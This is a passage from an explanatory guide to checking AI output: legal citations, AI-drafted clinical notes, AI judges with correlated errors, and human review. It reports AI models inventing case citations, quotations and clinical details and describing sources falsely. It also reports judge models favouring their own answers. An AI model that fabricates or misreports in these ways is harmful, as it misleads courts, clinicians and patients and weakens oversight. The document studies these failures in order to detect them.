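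A program can satisfy every relation and still be wrong. For example, all four tests would pass if the model doubled every dose. The relations can also be wrong. Many drugs have a maximum dose that applies however heavy the patient is, and a tester who forgets this will report a fault in a correct model. Metamorphic tests are good at finding errors, but passing them is only weak evidence that there are none, so they can't replace the 3,000 checked cases that support a claimed error rate of 1 in 1,000.

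### When the reference answer is wrong

Expected results come from people, who make mistakes. Liu, Xia and colleagues found defects in the reference solutions to 18 of HumanEval's 164 problems. Errors also occur in harder material, such as FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote to test AI. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the original problems contained errors, so FrontierMath's publisher issued a corrected version.

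As models improve, errors in the answer key account for more of their apparent failures. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 4 per cent of questions and a model on 1 per cent, independently. They will disagree on about 5 per cent of questions, and the model will be right in about four-fifths of those cases.

Rechecking answers where the model and the answer key disagree is sensible, but if reviewers recheck nothing else, the model's score can only go up. A fair review also samples the answers that match the key, in case both are wrong. The reviewers should not know which answer came from the model.

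Checking a model's final answer against a correct answer key doesn't show whether its reasoning was valid. Koren cites research showing that models often reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. This hardly matters if the hospital needs only the number, but a pharmacist who plans to apply the same reasoning to the next patient needs it to be valid.

The table sets out how far each kind of verdict goes.

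| Verdict | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel accepts a proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms, if the kernel has no relevant bug | Whether the statement matches the claim, and whether the author's written argument is valid |
| A checker accepts a certificate | This answer has the stated property | Whether the solver worked on the right problem |
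| A proof shows that code meets its specification | The code behaves as specified on every input | Whether the specification is right, and whether the compiler and hardware work |
| A calculation gives the same result | The number is right for this formula and these inputs, within the tolerance | Whether the formula and inputs are the right ones |
| A statistical analysis gives the same result | The estimates are right for this data and method | Whether the data, exclusions and method are those the author reports |
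| The software passes its tests | It gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, wrong expected results, and whether people can maintain the code |
| A metamorphic relation holds | The tested answers are consistent with each other | Whether any of them is right |
| A simulation shows no problem | The output works in the model with these settings | Whether the model and settings fit the real case |
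| A laboratory test succeeds | The effect occurred under these conditions, within measurement error | Other conditions, other people and later effects |
| The answer matches the key | The model and the key agree | Whether the key is right, and whether the reasoning is sound |

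## Checking statements against sources and records

Most of what language models write can't be run or recalculated. A legal brief or a hospital discharge summary consists largely of statements about what other documents contain, so checking it means reading those documents.

### Four questions for each claim

The checker first splits the text into single claims, each of which could be false while its neighbours are true, and finds the source for each one. Four questions follow, in this order:

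1. Existence: does the source exist?
2. Content: does it say this?
3. Support: does it support the conclusion drawn from it?
4. Validity: is it still valid?

Checking that a source exists before reading it saves work, because looking up a name takes seconds and reading a judgment may take an hour. An ordinary program can look up a case number or search a document for a quotation, and give the same answer every time. Deciding whether a source supports a conclusion usually takes a reader who understands both.

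Suppose a patient sues the hospital over an overdose, and an AI drafts this paragraph for the patient's lawyer (the case in it is invented):

> A hospital is liable for every error its software makes. In *Marsh v. Northfield Hospital* (2009), the court of appeal held that a hospital "answers for the equipment it chooses to use". The hospital chose the dosing program, so it is liable for the overdose.

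A search finds *Marsh*, with the right court and year, so the source exists. The quoted words are on page 14, so the content is right too. But the sentence continues "if it has neglected to maintain it". The court held the hospital liable for leaving a pump unserviced for three years, not for every fault in its equipment, so *Marsh* does not support the paragraph's claim.

The lawyer could rewrite the first sentence to say that a hospital is liable for equipment it has neglected, and then show that nobody had updated the dosing program. *Marsh* supports the rewritten sentence, but a search for later decisions shows that the state's supreme court overruled *Marsh* in 2019, so the new version fails on validity. A program that only looked up the case and searched for the quotation would have passed both versions.

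The paragraph also states that the hospital chose the program, a claim whose source is the hospital's purchase records. Lawyers can overlook such factual claims when they check only the case law. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes an appeal in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony, an error that only the trial record could expose.

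Courts increasingly see errors that a simple lookup does not catch. According to AEI, a think tank, the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases". In *An v. Archblock* (2025), the Delaware Court of Chancery dealt with a motion that attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to a real case. That case was about an arrest warrant, and the judge could not find the sentence in any case.

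Correcting a made-up quotation may leave a false claim in place. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes another Delaware case, in which opponents pointed out that a brief contained made-up quotations. The lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. He had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500.

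A text can also describe its source accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief whose author denied using generative AI for that section. The court did not determine where the citations had come from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a tracker of AI failures recorded the denial correctly but still listed the case as a generative AI incident.

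### Invented citations in court

The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known database of court decisions about material AI made up, mostly false citations. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

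The number of cases may have stopped rising. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, but delays in recording probably explain part of it. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, more than the total it then listed for the fourth quarter. Some of the additions must have been older decisions, so the latest figures are likely to rise.

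None of these counts is an error rate. The software vendor Clio calculates in its guide *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* that there has been about one documented US incident for every 41,000 cases filed since 2023. That ratio includes cases in which nobody used AI and leaves out false citations that nobody caught. Trackers also differ in what they include. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts suspected and disputed incidents along with confirmed ones. He categorises 64 per cent of his entries under people or companies without a lawyer and 18 per cent under lawyers.

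Many of the decisions end in a warning. In October 2026, Vaquill, a legal data company, analysed the 587 US entries in Charlotin's database that involved lawyers. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of them and ordered a payment in 158. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, although some of these sums include the other side's legal fees. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a severe example, in which a New York judge ended the case as a sanction and made the lawyer pay those who had uncovered the problem. Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the error promptly.

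Courts can sanction a lawyer for fake citations even when most of the citations are accurate. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal with 23 fake citations, in which the lawyer argued that 90 per cent of the citations were accurate. The court still imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake ones.

In the United States, the duty to check comes mainly from rules that predate AI. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who signed one set of unchecked filings had broken that rule. The Nebraska court said that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. The American Bar Association said in Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task.

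Some jurisdictions have added rules. Florida now requires filings to include verification that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* reports that California is considering changes, but argues that lawyers mainly need to follow the rules they already have. The Fifth Circuit considered and rejected a certification rule for AI. Read literally, Florida's wording covers existence and content. A lawyer who certified the paragraph about *Marsh* could satisfy it and still mislead the court, which is a reason to keep the broader duties even where courts add new rules.

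### Error rates in legal research

Studies of how often AI gets the law wrong have used very different measures. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites the best-known early study, by Dahl and colleagues, and UNC Law Library cites a later one by Magesh and colleagues on specialist legal tools. In the newest, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations.

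| Study | Systems | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues, 2024 | General chatbots answering questions about federal cases | A false answer | 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2) |
| Magesh and colleagues, 2025 | Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering | A false answer, or one whose source does not support it | 17% to 33% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | ChatGPT models drafting legal documents | A citation to no real case, or to a case with a different name | About 25% (GPT-3.5), 1.23% (GPT-4o, mid-2024), 6.57% (GPT-5.1) |

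The rows in the last column measure different things, so the column does not show a trend. The first two give the share of answers with an error, while the last gives the share of citations with an error and leaves out real cases that the model misdescribed. Only the figures within the last row are comparable, and they fall and then rise. Liu and colleagues concluded that the problem would not correct itself, but the newest model they tested dates from late 2025, and the fall in court cases during 2026 is some evidence against that conclusion.

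They also found that newer models put more citations in each document and cited lesser-known cases, which take longer to check. Checking can therefore take more work even as the error rate falls.

The newer evidence on AI tools sold to lawyers comes mostly from court cases. Vaquill found 117 US entries involving lawyers that named the AI tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of them named a legal product. These cases show that such tools still fail, but not how often, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each one without incident.

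*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) inaccurately describes the Magesh result as "fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses". The original category was much broader and included wrong answers with real citations. Checking only that the study exists and contains those numbers would not reveal the difference.

### Software that checks citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can find these errors. They took excerpts from appeal briefs written before 2022, planted one kind of error in half of them, and added some false case descriptions that models had produced. AI agents then searched legal databases and the web and marked passages as wrong. The agent built on GPT-5 caught the most errors.

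| Error | Question it fails | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| No such case, or the wrong case name | Existence | Over 80% |
| One or two words changed in a quotation | Content | 95.2% |
| Wrong page number | Content | 52.8% |
| False account of what the court decided | Content or support | 83.2% |
| Case since overruled | Validity | Not tested |

Overall, the GPT-5 agent caught 84.4 per cent of the planted errors, a false accept rate of 15.6 per cent, but 59 per cent of the passages it marked contained no planted error. Claude Code, an agent running the newer model Opus 4.8, raised fewer false alarms, at 24 per cent of the passages it marked, but missed 37 per cent of the errors. The GPT-5 agent would suit a law clerk with time to check every alarm. Neither agent is accurate enough to clear a brief alone, and general weaknesses of AI judges may add to these errors.

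About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. If errors are rarer in real briefs, a larger share of the alarms will be false. Real briefs are also much longer than the excerpts. The excerpts typically had two citations each, while the longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000. The GPT-5 agent already used up its 30-step limit on 29.5 per cent of the excerpts. Running out of steps accounted for more than a third of the errors it missed in the three error types Liu and colleagues examined closely.

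The agent found over ten slips that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. Simpler software could still do some of its work. If the full text of a judgment is available, a text search will find every altered quotation, including the one in 20 that GPT-5 missed.

### The fail-closed rule

When an agent runs out of steps before it reaches a citation, a reader who sees no mark beside the citation may assume that it passed. The *fail-closed rule* prevents this by accepting a claim only after the checker has confirmed it. The checker marks every other claim as rejected if it found evidence against the claim, or as unverified if it couldn't tell because of a missing page, a timeout or an ambiguous source.

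The main drawback of a fail-closed rule is that it blocks correct claims. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of US judgments, did not find. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 65.9 per cent of them as false, apparently because it treated a missing entry as proof that the case did not exist. The GPT-5 agent marked 33 as false and confirmed 40 from other sources. Under the rule, the other 59 would be marked unverified, so a person would have to review 92 of the 132 citations, all of them correct.

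Suppose that 50 of 1,000 citations are invented and the checker's database lacks a tenth of the 950 real ones. The checker will flag 145 citations as unverified, although 95 of them are real, so staff may start accepting flagged citations without checking them. If someone reports all 145 as fabricated, the error rate will appear to be 14.5 per cent when it is really 5 per cent. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* makes the point that published error rates in law depend on how complete the checker's database is.

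Better access to sources does more than a better model to reduce the number of sound arguments lost under a fail-closed rule. Court judgments are public in the United States, but the federal system charges by the page and commercial services can charge up to $100 a search. Of the judgments the agents retrieved, 19.9 per cent had no usable text or no page numbers, which helps explain the poor results on page references. People without a lawyer are the least likely to have a subscription, so the rule may force them to drop sound arguments. They would lose far fewer in Canada, which has a free database with nearly complete coverage of judgments since 2001.

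### Patient notes and missing facts

In clinical writing, the source is the patient's record or, when an AI drafts a note from a consultation, what the doctor and patient said. The same four questions apply. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* compared AI-drafted summaries with doctors' original notes. Reviewers found 11 cases in which the AI had made up details of follow-up care, such as appointments with specialists whom the note never mentioned. In two cases it got examination findings wrong, for example by calling a test positive when it was negative. In two others, it reported an interim plan as the final one. Those plans were in the record, but later entries had replaced them, so the claims failed only on validity.

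The reviewers' most common finding resulted partly from the test's use of redacted notes. In 15 cases, the AI had filled in words that were blacked out. A hospital that uses complete records would not see that error.

Unsupported statements are now fairly rare in the studies that count them, and omissions are more common. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites work by Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes. They found that 1.47 per cent were unsupported, and judged that 44 per cent of those could affect diagnosis or treatment. The omission rate was 3.45 per cent. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists two more studies with the same pattern. Song and colleagues (2025) counted six omissions and one invention in 50 notes, and the invention described procedures that had never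 taken place. Grolleau and colleagues (2026) found omissions in 25 of 100 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro and inventions in 2.

Surveys can make the same tools look much worse. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47 per cent of staff who answered a survey said they had seen the AI invent something. Staff who saw this only once are included, so the rate per note could still be low.

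Checking a summary claim by claim cannot find omissions, because it covers only the claims the summary contains. Suppose a summary for the ward reads "Weight 80 kg. No known allergies. Takes 80 mg twice a day." All three claims match the record, so the checker accepts them, even though the summary leaves out yesterday's blood test, which shows that the patient's kidneys are failing.

To find omissions, the checker has to work from the record to the summary. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) combines checks in both directions, pointing out unsupported claims and omitted facts to lawyers. Deciding which facts belong is difficult because a long record contains thousands and a summary has to leave most of them out. Knowing how the summary will be used can settle much of this beforehand. A summary that staff will use to set a dose needs the patient's weight,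 latest kidney result, allergies and other drugs, and a program can check that all four are there.

The fail-closed rule needs care here, because deleting an unverified claim can remove true information. A summary might mention a penicillin allergy that the checker can't find in the record because the patient only told a nurse about it that morning. It is safer to keep the line, label it "unverified" and ask the patient. But in a legal brief, it is usually right to remove a citation that nobody can confirm, provided the lawyer also removes any argument that depended on it.

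### When the source is wrong

All four questions depend on the source being better evidence than the text. This is less safe to assume with AI, because its output can enter the record and become the source for the next check. In the survey of scribe users, the invented details included drug allergies, blood pressures and weights. If a scribe adds a weight of 80 kg that nobody measured and a doctor signs the note, the dosing model will use that weight to calculate the dose. A pharmacist who then compares the dose with the record will find that they agree.

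Judgments can also rely on fabricated or misrepresented authorities. Charlotin lists a Georgia murder case in which the state's supreme court vacated a trial court's order in May 2026 after finding fabricated and misrepresented cases in it, and a Québec arbitration award that a court annulled because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist. Before they were set aside, both were real decisions that a lawyer could have cited and quoted correctly.

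*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes similar problems in government reports, so references in official publications also need checking.

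Web pages can be unreliable sources, and some exist only to influence AI. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) describes a network of 215,128 machine-written pages of software recommendations that became the third-largest source for one AI search engine's product advice. A second audit checked 1,826 of the engine's citations for claims about technology companies. For 34.7 per cent of them, the page would not open or contained none of the figures cited. That percentage includes both claims that could not be checked and claims the page did not support, so the share that was wrong could be much lower.

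Finding the same patient's weight in five notes adds little if four of the writers copied it from the first. The remedy is to trace an important claim back to where it was first recorded, such as the reading on the ward's scales, the recording of the consultation or the original court judgment. This takes longer, so it makes sense to do it for the few facts a decision depends on.

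## Using other AI models as checkers

Tracing every important claim to its source takes more staff time than most organisations have. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that AI output grows faster than people's capacity to review it. One response is to have a second AI model check the first. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that some UK business leaders already do this. It describes a survey by the research company GWI in which 56 per cent of leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Whether a second model helps depends mainly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

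### Four ways to use a second model

A model that examines another model's output is often called an *AI judge*. The hospital could use one to check its dosing model in several ways.

**Scoring against a rubric.** The judge model receives the dose line and a written list of criteria, and reports whether the line meets each one. If a pharmacist writes the criterion "the frequency suits the latest kidney result", the check uses the pharmacist's knowledge, even if neither model would have checked kidney function on its own. If the only criterion is that the dose is "appropriate", the rubric adds only the judge's opinion.

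**Comparing answers.** The second model works out the dose from the patient's record without seeing the first answer, and a program compares the two. If they differ, at least one is wrong. If they match, that is good evidence only when the two models tend to err on different patients or in different ways. (Developers also ask judges which of two answers is better, but the better one may still be wrong.)

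**Searching for counterexamples.** If a model writes a general dosing rule, a second model can look for a patient who would get an overdose under it. A pharmacist can confirm the overdose from the drug's label, so the finding is useful even if the second model is unreliable. If the second model finds no such patient, that may only mean that both models have the same blind spot.

In **voting**, several models judge the same line and the majority decides. This removes mistakes that only a minority of the models make, but not those that most of them share.

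### When the model and the checker fail together

Let *p* be the chance that the dosing model gets a line wrong, and *q* the chance that the checker gives the wrong verdict on a line. A wrong dose gets through when both happen at once. If the two events were independent, the chance of this would be *pq*. In general it is

*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two kinds of error. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, because √(*p*(1 − *p*)) is the standard deviation of an event that happens with probability *p*.

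The table shows the results when *p* and *q* are both 5 per cent.

| Correlation *ρ* | Lines where both fail | Wrong lines that the checker accepts | Accepted lines that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 0.28% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 28.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 5% |

In every row, the checker gives the right verdict on 95 per cent of lines, so a supplier who quotes that figure tells the hospital almost nothing about how many wrong doses will reach a nurse.

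A low correlation isn't enough either, because the checker's own error rate matters. If a checker with *ρ* = 0.3 misjudges 15 per cent of lines, it and the dosing model would both be wrong on 3.1 per cent of all lines, compared with 2.6 per cent for the checker that is more correlated but more accurate.

Errors can also coincide because both models read the same faulty record. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar criticism of self-driving cars in which a separate safety system relies on the main system's picture of the road. If the main system misses a pedestrian, the safety system can't protect that person.

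### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, first proposed in 1978, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions are run, and the output is chosen by majority vote. Its advocates assumed that teams working separately would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

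Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They agreed not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But in 1,255 cases, at least two versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened in about 126 cases.

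The students had not copied each other, and the coinciding failures often involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, several students tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

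The programs were short and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so we can't assume the tenfold excess applies elsewhere. Versions that fail on the same case may also give different wrong answers, which a comparison would expose. Knight and Leveson concluded that nobody should calculate a system's reliability by assuming that its versions fail independently, not that multiple versions are useless. Their result is topical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, AI has made it cheap to produce many versions of a program.

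Testing can't confirm that failures are independent when the systems are very reliable. If a model and its checker each fail once in 10,000 cases, independence would imply that they fail together once in 100 million. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this directly would take 300 million tests without a joint failure. A correlation of only 0.01 would make joint failures about a hundred times more common, at one in a million, and a few thousand tests would almost certainly miss them. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore say that independence can't feasibly be validated, though testers can gain modest confidence in it and can detect signs that it is absent. They also see no strong reason to believe in it, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret, and testers keep finding new ones.

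They still favour diverse components as one of several layers of defence. The hospital could use an AI checker on the ward to reduce the number of wrong doses that reach the conventional blocking program, as long as its safety argument doesn't depend on multiplying the two failure rates.

### How often models share mistakes

Language models learn from overlapping text, so they can be expected to share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on errors somewhat more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

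The overlap can be larger in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

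AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because all sensible forecasters will be wrong about a surprising event.

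Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much a panel of correlated judges is worth. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes they are equivalent to is

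*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.391, this gives the equivalent of 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1 per cent of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges had been independent and equally accurate, about 0.02 per cent of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

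Ambiguous items probably explain part of the result, but not most of it. Some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings that the models happened to share, but even on items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. On a different task with fixed right answers, it was worth 1.99. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

The panel was never clearly better than its best member. It scored 72.0 per cent against the best judge's 71.8 on one set of items, and 6.5 and 2.5 points lower than the best judge on two others. But a hospital can't know which judge is best without checked cases. Kohli cites earlier work in which panels of smaller models beat a single large judge, so a panel may be a reasonable choice for someone without such cases. The panel's disagreements also show which items to send to a person, because the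 majority was right only 63.1 per cent of the time when the nine judges were not unanimous.

### Does a different supplier help?

As a precaution, people often choose a checker from another company. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied the question more directly in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 open models from five families. They had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, and used probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity.

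With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8. With another kind of probe, correlation was also lower across families, but the share was higher, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent among individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models were related. These models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges what another has written.

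A different supplier may still help with another problem, which is that judges tend to favour their own work. This bias is hard to measure because a judge's own answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from real quality by comparing the judge's scores with trusted judgements of the same answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8 per cent of the bias, which suggests that judges favour a familiar kind of answer even when they can't see which model wrote it.

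Other studies find a less consistent effect. *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in weaker Claude models, and the reverse in a small Llama model. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports differences of +3.8, +2.6 and −2.8 percentage points for judges scoring smaller models from their own family. The hospital therefore has to measure whether its own judge is biased, and by how much.

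### Weaker judges and stronger models

Organisations often want to check a large model with a small, inexpensive one, or have to check this year's model with last year's. Kim and colleagues tested what happens when one model judges others by comparing their answers with its own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted errors that both had made. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

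Suppose the dosing model gets 98 of 100 lines right and the judge, working alone, gets 90 right. The judge also gets both of the dosing model's errors wrong, and gives the same wrong dose on one of them. It will raise nine alarms, eight on lines that the dosing model got right and one on a real error. The other real error goes undetected, and the dosing model appears to be 91 per cent accurate.

A weak judge can't easily replace labelled cases either. Kohli cites a 2025 theorem by Dorner and colleagues about measuring a model's accuracy with a judge's verdicts, corrected using a sample of true answers. If the judge is no more capable than the model, no correction method can reduce the number of true answers needed by more than half. If the hospital would otherwise need a pharmacist to check 3,000 doses to measure accuracy precisely enough, it would still need at least 1,500 checked when using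 such a judge.

Newer evidence gives little reason to expect weak judges to recognise their limits. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, answers by a Qwen model came first in fewer than 1 per cent of judgements, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

These results concern judges that have to work out the answer or rely on their own opinion. A proof assistant's kernel is far less capable than any language model, yet it can check proofs written by any of them, because checking each step takes no mathematical insight. A weak model can also check well if the hospital gives it an easy enough question.

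### What an AI checker can add

Even a checker with strongly correlated errors can be useful. Suppose the ward produces 200 dose lines a day, of which ten are wrong, and the checker has the 5 per cent error rate and correlation of 0.5 from the table. It will flag between nine and ten lines a day, about half of them actually wrong. A pharmacist who reads ten lines chosen at random would find one wrong line every two days, on average. Reading the flagged lines instead would find almost five a day. The checker misses the other five, so it can help direct the pharmacist's attention but doesn't justify ignoring the unflagged lines.

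The gains should be larger when the checker has something that the dosing model lacked. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which models asked to correct their own reasoning often did worse, and apparent improvements disappeared when the researchers removed outside feedback. The hospital can supply such feedback in three ways:

- **Tools.** The checker can run a program that multiplies the weight by the dose per kilogram, instead of estimating the product.
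- **Other evidence.** It can read the kidney result from the laboratory's system, instead of the summary that the dosing model used.
- **An easier question.** It can report whether the latest kidney result is below the threshold on the label, instead of whether the dose is safe.

The agent that checked legal citations had two of these advantages. It could search databases of judgments, and it only had to judge citations in an existing brief. It still missed 15.6 per cent of the planted errors.

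If a question is narrow enough, an ordinary program may be able to answer it. If a patient's kidney result is a number in a database, a hospital doesn't need a language model to compare it with a threshold. AI checkers are most useful for evidence that ordinary programs handle badly, such as a nurse's typed note that the patient has started dialysis.

### Qualifying an AI checker

Kim and colleagues advise anyone who estimates error rates with an AI judge to calibrate each pair of model and judge on cases with known answers. For the hospital, that could mean the following procedure:

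1. **Set the limit.** Work out from the target for residual errors how many wrong outputs the checker may accept.
2. **Collect local cases.** Take the dosing model's outputs for the hospital's own patients, and have pharmacists judge them before they see the checker's verdicts.
3. **Plant errors.** Add wrong doses of every kind on the hazard list, such as a doubled frequency, a wrong unit or another patient's weight.
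4. **Restrict the inputs.** Give the checker the record, the label and the dose line. Withhold the dosing model's name, its confidence score and its reasoning, which might persuade the checker to accept a mistake.
5. **Run the checker as staff will use it.** Keep the same instructions, tools and time limits, and count a missing verdict as "unverified".
6. **Measure both error rates.** Report false accepts and false rejects with confidence intervals, separately for planted errors, the model's own errors and important groups of patients.
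7. **Requalify after changes.** Repeat the measurement when either model, the instructions or the sources change.

The separate figures in step 6 matter because planted errors may be easier to catch than the model's own. Suppose the checker misses 10 of 200 planted errors (5 per cent) and 16 of 40 errors that the dosing model made itself (40 per cent). The pooled false accept rate is about 11 per cent, but the errors on the ward will be the model's own, so 40 per cent is the relevant figure. With only 40 cases, the true rate could be above 50 per cent. Planted errors are still useful for testing rare and dangerous mistakes that might not turn up among the local cases.

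The hospital must requalify the checker even when only the dosing model changes. An upgrade may remove the easy errors that the checker used to catch and leave the hard ones that both models make. The checker's false accept rate would then rise even though the checker had not changed. If the hospital instead replaces the checker with a more accurate model, it should measure whether the new checker shares more of the dosing model's errors than the old one did.

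Between these measurements, even without a pharmacist, a test can reveal some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a pair of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", in separate questions. Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. In their example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The test detects those 6 without anyone knowing the right answers. It misses the other 4 because both models accept only the false claim, which looks the same as agreeing on the right answer.

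The hospital could ask its two models, in separate questions, whether a dose is within the label's range and whether it is outside it. If they answered yes to both more often over time, the hospital would have reason to requalify the checker early. A low rate of these contradictions would not be reassuring, because two models that both ignore kidney function can give consistent answers about the wrong dose.

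## Organising human review

When an AI checker flags a doubtful output, someone has to review it, such as the pharmacist on a ward, the lawyer who signs a brief, or the doctor who signs an AI-written note. The signature, which defenders of such systems often cite as the final safeguard, is only as good as the signer's ability to catch errors. Researchers have now measured that ability in several professions.

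### What reviewers catch

The usual way to test human reviewers is to give professionals material with known errors and count how many they notice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, collects three such results for clinicians, one each from Biro, Bedi and Shen and their colleagues. *EduPanel* (2026) adds one from education, in which experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos.

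| Study | Reviewers | Errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, 2025 | Physicians | Planted omissions and objective errors | About 25% to 33% of each |
| Bedi and colleagues, 2026 | Clinicians with the source document beside them | Omissions | 50.4% |
| Shen and colleagues, 2026 | 12 radiologists | Missing words that a reader can detect from the text alone | 42% to 92%, average 61.8% |
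| *EduPanel*, 2026 | Education experts | Planted errors in AI assessments | 44% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the professions. For example, a missing word is easier to notice than a missing allergy because it breaks the sentence, whereas nothing in the note shows that the allergy was left out. The education experts also faulted 10 per cent of the correct outputs. *LLM Judges* does not report this rate for the other three studies, so their catch rates are hard to interpret.

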